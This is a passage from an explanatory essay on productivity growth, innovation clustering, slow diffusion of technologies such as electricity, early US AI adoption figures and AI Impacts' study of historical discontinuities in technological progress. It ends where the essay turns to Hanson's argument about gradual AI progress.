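Five years is a short time, and Baily warns that falling TFP may reflect errors in the data, poor investments or goods that nobody bought. Some progress in computing is also recorded outside US manufacturing, because Apple no longer manufactures in the United States and the statistics count Google and Facebook as service businesses. Even so, manufacturing had relied on one industry for productivity growth for decades, and no other industry replaced it on a similar scale.

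### Uneven industries and a steady total

Total productivity growth can be steady even when it is uneven across industries, if new leaders keep replacing old ones. For example, an economy might have 20 industries with equal and constant shares of value added. In each decade, productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in a different pair of industries and does not grow in the other 18. National TFP then grows by 1 per cent a year in every decade, although the Harberger coefficient is 0.47.

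Real industries take turns less regularly than this. If each of the 20 had an independent one-in-ten chance of leading in any decade, a decade would still have two leaders on average, but about one decade in eight would have none, and national TFP would not grow. With 1,000 small industries and the same odds, growth would stay close to 1 per cent, for the same reason that the economy of 1,000 invented firms grew almost steadily. How steady growth is therefore depends on how many separate sources it has at any time. When one industry supplies two-fifths of the gains for a generation, national growth depends heavily on that industry.

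US TFP growth fell abruptly around 1973, from 2.2 to 0.6 per cent a year, according to Baily. He finds the suddenness puzzling, since a gradual exhaustion of good ideas should have produced a gradual decline. Labour productivity growth slowed in almost all the advanced economies at around the same time, which suggests a common cause more than the failure of one American industry. The revival of 1995–2004 is easier to connect to a particular industry, because making computers and communications equipment supplied about 44 per cent of TFP growth in those years.

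But these were changes in the rate of growth, not jumps in the level of productivity. Even at its peak contribution of 0.72 percentage points a year, the computer industry would have taken about ten years to raise national productivity by 7 per cent. Someone who extrapolated the 1994 growth rate would have been wrong about the next decade, but the error would have grown slowly enough to notice.

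## Whether innovation comes in waves, and how slowly it spreads

US productivity growth slowed abruptly around 1973 and revived in the mid-1990s, possibly because major inventions come in waves. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter published the best-known version of this idea in 1939. He argued that entrepreneurs turn existing inventions into radically new products, imitators follow, and the economy booms until competition erodes the profits. His theory seemed to explain the "long waves" of about fifty years that some economists saw in prices and output.

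In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that depressions cause innovations to bunch together. While established products sell well, firms have little incentive to risk money on radical ones. When profits fall in a depression, firms become desperate enough to try, so inventions that have been waiting for years reach the market at about the same time. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that Schumpeter never made this claim. He thought one innovation could start a wave if it was radical enough.

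The evidence depends on lists of major innovations and their dates, which are hard to compile. Christopher Freeman and two colleagues objected that Mensch took his data from a book whose selection of inventions was never meant to be representative. Alfred Kleinknecht defended the clustering theory by combining several lists, but he counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one list.

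### Comparing the dates with chance

Random events often look clustered. If innovations arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly *k* innovations in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

*P*(*k*) = λ<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

If major innovations arrive at random, at an average of one a year, a typical century has about 37 years with none and eight with three or more. A historian could easily mistake those eight years for bursts of creativity.

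The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If innovations cluster, the variance exceeds the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. For example, if good years with an average of 1.5 innovations alternate with bad years with an average of 0.5, the mean is 1 but the variance is 1.25.

The test also has to allow for a long-term trend. Silverberg reports that he and Doris Lehnert found that the rate of major innovations grew by between 0.5 and 1 per cent a year, enough to make it about three to seven times higher after two centuries. Without a correction for this growth, the larger number of innovations in later decades would look like a cluster. Silverberg also criticises a study by Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou for using tests that assume a bell curve, and for comparing periods chosen from the supposed dates of long waves. Choosing periods this way can make random highs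 and lows look meaningful.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the Waves*, built a new combined list of innovations, counting each one once. They compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate varies at random and the variance is larger than the mean. The negative binomial fitted better even after they allowed for a curved trend, so the innovations did cluster. But they found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that a busy period made the next one busier. The data supported only the weakest version of the theory, that the counts vary more than chance would produce.

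De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, disagree. They fitted repeating waves to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But those 213 years cover only three and a half 61-year cycles. The model also fits a separate length, strength and starting point for each cycle, so with five cycles it can easily match chance patterns in the data. Random clustering seems the safer conclusion, and if it is right, forecasters can't predict when the next cluster will come.

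Even a real cluster of innovations would not raise productivity at once. Silverberg and Lehnert found almost no correlation between innovation and productivity growth in the same years, but innovation was a good predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later. In their model, innovations that arrive at random but spread slowly are enough to produce irregular economic swings lasting 40 to 60 years.

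### Two centuries of steady growth

US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). At that rate it doubles about every 41 years and rises 29-fold in two centuries. Railways, electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and none moved growth far from that average for long.

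This steadiness is hard to explain. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a larger economy with more inventors should grow faster. One suggested explanation is steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while growth in income per person held up. Roodman therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from a longer pattern.

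Some economists doubt that productivity compounds. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years and is then growing by 1 per cent a year. With 2 per cent compound growth, it would have reached 269. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit additive growth better than compound growth.

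Philippon's series still has a few breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gain increased. Like the 1973 slowdown, these breaks changed the slope of the curve without making its level jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

Over much longer periods, growth has clearly sped up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000, Hanson fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The model has three "modes", each with its own constant growth rate:

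| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson combined an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, with the formula

output = (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

A high value of *a* means the new mode replaces the old one and growth changes abruptly, while a value near zero means the two depend on each other and the change is gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for industry. So the Industrial Revolution was a slow transition even in Hanson's preferred model, which is why industry does not become dominant until 2020.

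Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the growth mode before it. If another mode did the same, the economy would double about every two weeks. The abstract of Hanson's later version, from December 2000, gives a doubling time measured in days. He thought the change might come within a century, and that one possible cause was machines that replace most human labour.

In his example, the new mode raises the growth rate by only 6 per cent in the first noticeable year, for example from 4 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Smooth growth up to 2040 would give almost no warning of such a change.

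The forecast rests on only two or three past transitions. The model has also done poorly since Hanson published it. His figures imply that world output should have doubled about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century, but by Roodman's estimates it took about 19.

### How much the early figures can show

Roodman proposes smooth acceleration instead of separate modes. In its simplest form, his model is

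growth rate of output = *s* × (output)<sup>*B*</sup>

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. If one takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after it 9, and infinitely many more would fit into 43 years. Nothing real can grow to infinity, but his full model, which includes random shocks, gives 2047 as the median date at which it would happen. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests.

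Both models use very poor data. Hanson's figures for 10,000 BC onwards rely partly on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave about a third of countries the same growth rate for the first millennium. They also preferred their estimate of world population in AD 1 partly because it fitted an exponential curve. A good fit between an exponential model and these numbers is therefore partly circular.

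Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reviews several other data sets, including archaeological ones. He found little evidence of continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and thinks a single change of pace fits the data at least as well. In reply, Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that a model with three separate growth modes needs more adjustable parameters than smooth acceleration and fits the more reliable figures after 1500 very badly.

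Roodman's model fits the same period poorly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that world output would reach its actual 1820 level by that year. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, he said that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

The data show that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, which counts against treating 1.7 per cent a year as a law of nature. They can't show whether earlier growth came in steps or accelerated all along, and they are much too weak to support a forecast that the economy will double in weeks.

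### Why a general-purpose technology rarely shows as a jump

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb and the dynamo to distinguish two kinds of invention. Better lighting made nearly every workplace more productive, but the gains stopped once every workplace had it. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts and electric arc furnaces for scrap steel. This made it a general-purpose technology, and its gains came as a long series of overlapping improvements.

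Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The easiest first step was to replace the engine with a large electric motor and keep the belts, which saved some energy. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a sound factory to build one.

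In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

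Adoption of this kind usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because few firms know the technology, speeds up as they copy one another, and slows when only reluctant firms remain. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share of firms that have adopted = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year by which half of firms have adopted, and *r* sets the speed of adoption. Adoption is fastest at *m*, when *r*/4 of all firms adopt per year.

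Suppose a technology makes each firm that adopts it 20 per cent more productive. If it takes 30 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to national productivity growth in its peak year. The peak is about 2.2 points if the spread takes nine years, and nearly 7 if it takes three. How fast an invention spreads can therefore determine whether it is barely noticeable in national productivity figures or accounts for most of the growth in them.

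Productivity can seem to fall when firms first adopt a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around a new technology, and output drops to 90. In the third year they return to production and output reaches 120.

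Official statistics show productivity falling by 10 per cent and later jumping by a third, though the lasting gain is 20 per cent. During those two years the ten workers were developing a better way to run the firm, which statisticians mostly don't count as output, so the figures understate progress early on and exaggerate it later. When firms make the change in different years, the early losses of some also hide the later gains of others.

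Slow copying between firms can also hold back growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, notes that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth was weak. One explanation it considers is that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. If so, a larger supply of ideas from AI would not by itself speed up growth.

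### Firms that invest in bursts

Real firms often change in leaps, as those in the invented economy did. In 1998 Mark Doms and Timothy Dunne showed that many American factories invest little in most years and do much of their investing in a few bursts. They do this because much of the cost of a change is the same whatever its size. If a bakery has to close for a week whether it installs one new oven or several, it makes sense to replace all its ovens at once.

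With thousands of bakeries on different schedules, national investment is fairly steady. A tax break or a fall in interest rates could disrupt this by leading many bakeries to buy in the same year. In 2008 Aubhik Khan and Julia Thomas argued that prices largely prevent such a rush. In their model, when many firms want to invest at once, interest rates and wages rise and some firms wait. Total investment then behaves almost as it would if every firm invested smoothly.

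Thomas Winberry (2021) disagrees, because real interest rates do not move over the business cycle as they do in that model. When he built more realistic interest rates into his own model, the bursts affected the total. A tax incentive raised investment more in a boom than in a recession, because in a boom more firms were already close to investing. Independent timing therefore only partly explains why the total stays smooth, and a strong enough common incentive can overcome it.

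Automation also comes in bursts. James Bessen and colleagues looked for "spikes" at Dutch firms, meaning years when a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation. Workers became more likely to leave after a spike, but far fewer lost their jobs than in a typical mass layoff. They also left gradually, so a sudden purchase can have slow effects even within one firm.

### AI as a normal technology

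Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but hospitals, banks and courts change much more slowly because they have to test products, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

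Critics think the comparison with electricity understates how fast AI can spread. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have taken up chatbots unusually quickly, even in cautious professions. Employees can start using one without waiting for their employer to plan anything. A reader commenting on EIG's article added that an AI system can pass everything it has learned to another by copying its weights (the numbers set during training), whereas each human has to be taught.

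AI developers can also use their own systems for research long before most other firms have reorganised. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay the economic benefits but do little to slow the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about national productivity than about what the most advanced AI systems will be able to do.

### How quickly American firms are adopting AI

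The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services. It then began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

On the newer question, the share rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. A chart of the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3 per cent in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The chart marks a change in the question's wording, so some of that rise may not be real.

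Other measures give much higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports both the share of firms that use AI and the share weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business survey with a survey of individual workers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census figures by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

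| What the figure counts | Source | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with 250 or more workers | Willison | October 2026 (average of six surveys) | 40.7% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, US | Allen | November 2025 | 41% |
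| Firms in four countries | Yotzov and colleagues | Early 2026 | 69% |

Much of the gap comes from firm size, because most employers are very small and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. Workers may also use AI without their employers knowing.

So far, AI adoption by American firms has been gradual and increasingly predictable. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, summarised by the trade site TechInformed, compares firms' plans to use AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2023 adoption grew only about half as fast as firms had expected. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were doing so by the second quarter of 2026.

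### Motors and software

If AI use follows a logistic curve that ends with every firm using it, the Census figures imply that it will take nine to twelve years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms. The lower figure comes from Kent Applied's chart and the higher from the rise between November and July. The same calculation with David's figures gives about 30 years for electric motors, so AI is spreading roughly three times as fast. A few months of data can't determine the shape of the whole curve, and some firms may never need AI, but a difference this large is probably real.

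It is also unsurprising, since a firm can subscribe to an AI service in minutes and needs no wiring, new machines or new building. But David's figures show how much of a factory's power came from electric motors, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee drafts letters with it. A fairer comparison would use the share of a firm's work that AI does.

Access to AI has spread much faster than access to electric power did, but there is little sign yet that firms are reorganising their work any faster. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

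Once firms have reorganised, though, improvements to online software can reach them faster than improvements to motors reached factories. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. When an AI company updates a model, all the firms that rent it can get the new version on the same day. The more work those firms have already handed over to AI, the more a single update could change their output at the same time.

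## How often past technologies improved in sudden jumps

US productivity growth has sped up or slowed down several times without a jump in the level of productivity. But national productivity combines thousands of technologies, so a jump in any one of them could be too small to see in the total. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo therefore studied single technologies. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated April 2020) reports how often measures such as the speed of a message or the height of a tower leapt ahead of their past trends. They wanted a starting point for judging whether AI is likely to do the same.

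### Measuring a jump

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now scores 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the progress came 95 years early:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years since the last value

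For exponential trends, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of more than 100 years is "large". Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a century's progress in a single day does not count as a jump if the technology made no progress in the century before.

One of the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the past trend, and called it "robust" if it was. When the earlier data are few and scattered, the best-fitting line is mostly a guess, so a new value far from it is not very surprising.

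Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A fivefold improvement equals about 160 years of progress on a trend that grows 1 per cent a year, but only four years on one that grows 50 per cent a year. Measuring in years is reasonable if the aim is to find out how much warning people lost, but a field such as computing could improve in big steps and still have no jumps by this measure.

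### Ten large, clear jumps

The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. The 88 jumps they found came from 63 events, because one event can move several measures. For 48 of those events, the past trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them.

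| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
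| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

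Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, although that figure includes long ancient periods with poor records. These jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, or 38 per cent in the trends that had any.

The other 86 per cent came from moderate jumps and jumps from unclear trends, as well as small steps. Even so, most progress on these measures came without a large, clear break. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

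### One invention, several measures

Nuclear weapons were the biggest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years using other trend lines.

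The cost of an explosion changed much less at first. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more atomic bomb in the mid-1940s cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb. Nuclear explosions later became far cheaper than TNT. A 2013 US plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 a ton.

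These figures are rough. The cost of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot gives an admiral an estimate just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts. Cost per ton also excludes delivery. A single aircraft could carry a nuclear bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, so nuclear weapons may have cut the cost of destroying a city much more sharply than the cost of explosive energy.

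The first transatlantic telegraph sped up short messages but not long ones. Until 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry news between New York and London. The cable was much faster for a message of 140 characters, the length AI Impacts used. But a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to transmit, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate, Grace calculates, anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

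The cable also failed after six weeks, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* dates the first permanent one to 1866. The amount of information cables can carry has grown much more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of even ten years in total transatlantic capacity since 1956. It also found none since 1840 in capacity multiplied by distance, a measure that covers every communications technology. AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

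Some famous inventions were hardly jumps at all. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibres from their seeds, is often credited with creating the cotton economy of the American South. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts it only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day.

Its effect on costs is harder to judge. Most plantations apparently had one of the new gins within five years, so it must have suited many growers. But it damaged the fibre, and some growers still used foot-powered gins sixty years later. American cotton production was also growing about as fast before 1793 as after. The historian Angela Lakwete argues that the gin's history was one of continuity. The evidence is thin, partly because, as *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* points out, very few historians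 have studied the machine seriously.

Penicillin did not produce a jump in US deaths from syphilis. The sharpest fall came around 1940, two years before the country had enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people, and it equalled only five years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin was also no better at curing patients who finished treatment. The older drugs, arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of them, compared with about 85 per cent for penicillin.

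However, the older treatment took about a year and could poison the patient, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days. Of every 100 people who started treatment, the older drugs may therefore have cured about 23 and penicillin more than 80. AI Impacts still doubts that this was a large jump, because treatment was already improving quickly. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910, had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have cured the disease.

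### Chess programs and AlexNet

The investigation covered two measures of AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and gives them Elo ratings. The gap between two programs' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and, at about the same time, a much stronger program took the lead.

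A dramatic event can occur even when a technology is improving smoothly. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to huge press coverage. But according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the highest computer rating on the Swedish list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. The list rates programs running on standard hardware, so it would not show a jump that depended on a special machine such as Deep Blue.

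The other measure came from ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the rate to 16.4 per cent, while every other team was still above 25 per cent. Its success helped make neural networks the standard approach to AI.

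AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled only three years of progress at the previous rate. The estimate rises to four years if each halving of the error rate counts as equal progress, and to six if progress is measured as 1 divided by the error rate.

The best error rate in the image-recognition contest fell by about 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. A ten-year jump in 2012 would have required that year's expected progress plus ten more years' worth, or about 26 points in total, which AlexNet could have achieved only by labeling every photograph correctly. The trend was also based on just two contests. The result shows that AlexNet was not decades ahead of its time, but it is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

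### Features and economic value

The researchers sorted their measures by how closely each matched what people wanted from a technology. A feature is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A value measure also accounts for costs. They also separated products from technical results, such as the energy of a particle accelerator, and from figures for whole industries or societies.

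| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends in product features but only 2 of 6 trends in product performance. If the kind of measure made no difference, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. That calculation treats the trends as independent, but they are not, since the Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, counts as a jump in three closely related measures of height. Records of structures also go back thousands of years, which gives them more time to contain a jump.

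The count of zero large jumps in performance is also uncertain. It seems to leave out two early improvements in cotton gins, in 1747 and 1788, that each appear to equal more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts suspects that these jumps appear only because records are missing.

There are good reasons to expect the pattern anyway. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when people care about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it and find plenty of small ones. Engineers can also reach an extreme value on one feature by sacrificing others, and a measure of value would count those sacrifices. The Paris Gun fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, but the shells were small, the aim was poor and the barrel wore out quickly. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never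 filled its holds and lost money for years.

This supports a limited version of Hanson's view. Large jumps are fairly easy to find in what a technology can do, but harder to find in what it is worth. The researchers had very few measures of value, though, partly because historical cost data are scarce.

### What produces a jump

Four of the ten events set records for speed across the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle could not compete until it had enough range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the ocean without a stop required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but the Atlantic record reflected none of this progress until 1919, when one made the crossing at about four times the speed of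 the fastest liner.

The missile had to break the record by an even larger factor. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record had flown at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. A measure can therefore jump far above its past trend even when the people who know the new technology best expect it.

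Discoveries in physics caused two of the other jumps. AI Impacts attributes the power of nuclear weapons mainly to the fact that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and less to the threshold at which a chain reaction starts. Physicists thought that theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin.

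Money also mattered. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that physicists did not discover that a bomb was possible until it was already worth building. If they had known earlier, when it was barely worth the cost, governments might have approached it more gradually.

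A few jumps each depended on one determined person. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* although there was never enough demand for it. Cyrus Field kept raising money for an Atlantic cable after repeated failures, and may have brought it forward by years.

Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace infers that people should expect more fast progress after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

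Part of the link may come from gaps in the data. Suppose a technology gains 2 units a year, then speeds up to a steady 20 units a year, and the next data point comes 20 years later. The technology has gained 400 units, which would have taken 200 years at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of 180 years even though nothing happened suddenly. Historians' estimates of book production, which AI Impacts sampled only every 50 or 100 years, are especially prone to this problem.

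### How the choice of trend line changes the answer

The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researchers extrapolate. AI Impacts normally assumes that progress is linear or exponential. On that assumption, its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) counts eleven jumps in the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their weight. With a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, there are no jumps, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend falls from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

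The hyperbola fits the warships well, but it predicts infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* could not have been much more than 11 or 13 years early on such a curve, because the curve reaches infinity after about that long. A forecaster who trusted the hyperbola in 1858 would have been less surprised by the *Great Eastern*, but far more surprised that, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for the next forty years.

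Nuño Sempere, who investigated jumps separately, had the same difficulty with trips around the world. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures each record both by the time saved and by the number of times the journey time halved.

| Year | New way of travelling | Size of jump, by time saved | Size of jump, by halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later explorers follow the first two voyages | 203 years | 240 years |
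| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin circled the world in about an eighteenth of the previous record time, but this saved only 31 hours, so his flight was barely ahead of the trend measured in hours. Counting halvings of the record time seems better here, because a straight-line trend in hours would soon give negative journey times. The jumps of 1586 and 1870 are large on both measures, although Sempere has most confidence in the data from 1870 onwards.

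### How the researchers chose their trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved in sudden jumps. Some came from a public appeal that, as Discover reported, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that this skews the sample heavily towards large jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Of the trends in the sample, 32 per cent had a large, clear jump, and the share among ordinary trends is probably lower.

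However, the study may undercount jumps for two reasons. It covers only part of the history of some trends, and its measure makes jumps rare in any field that already improves quickly. The upper bound is therefore more convincing for bridges and ships than for software.

Sempere's work does not solve the selection problem. He studied the *Great Eastern* because somebody had suggested it as a surprising case, and he warns against drawing general frequencies from it. His estimate of about 40 years for the ship is not a correction to AI Impacts' 400, because the two figures measure different things. Sempere counted the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899, whereas AI Impacts counted how many years of past progress the ship represented.

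He proposes working through a list of the branches of engineering instead of collecting striking examples. Grace also suggests a more random sample for later research. AI Impacts has revised several of its case studies since 2020, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole investigation with randomly chosen trends.

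## The argument from many small innovations to gradual AI progress

Large, clear jumps seem to have been uncommon in past technologies, and Hanson expects AI to be much the same. His argument that no AI project will leave the others far behind runs as follows:

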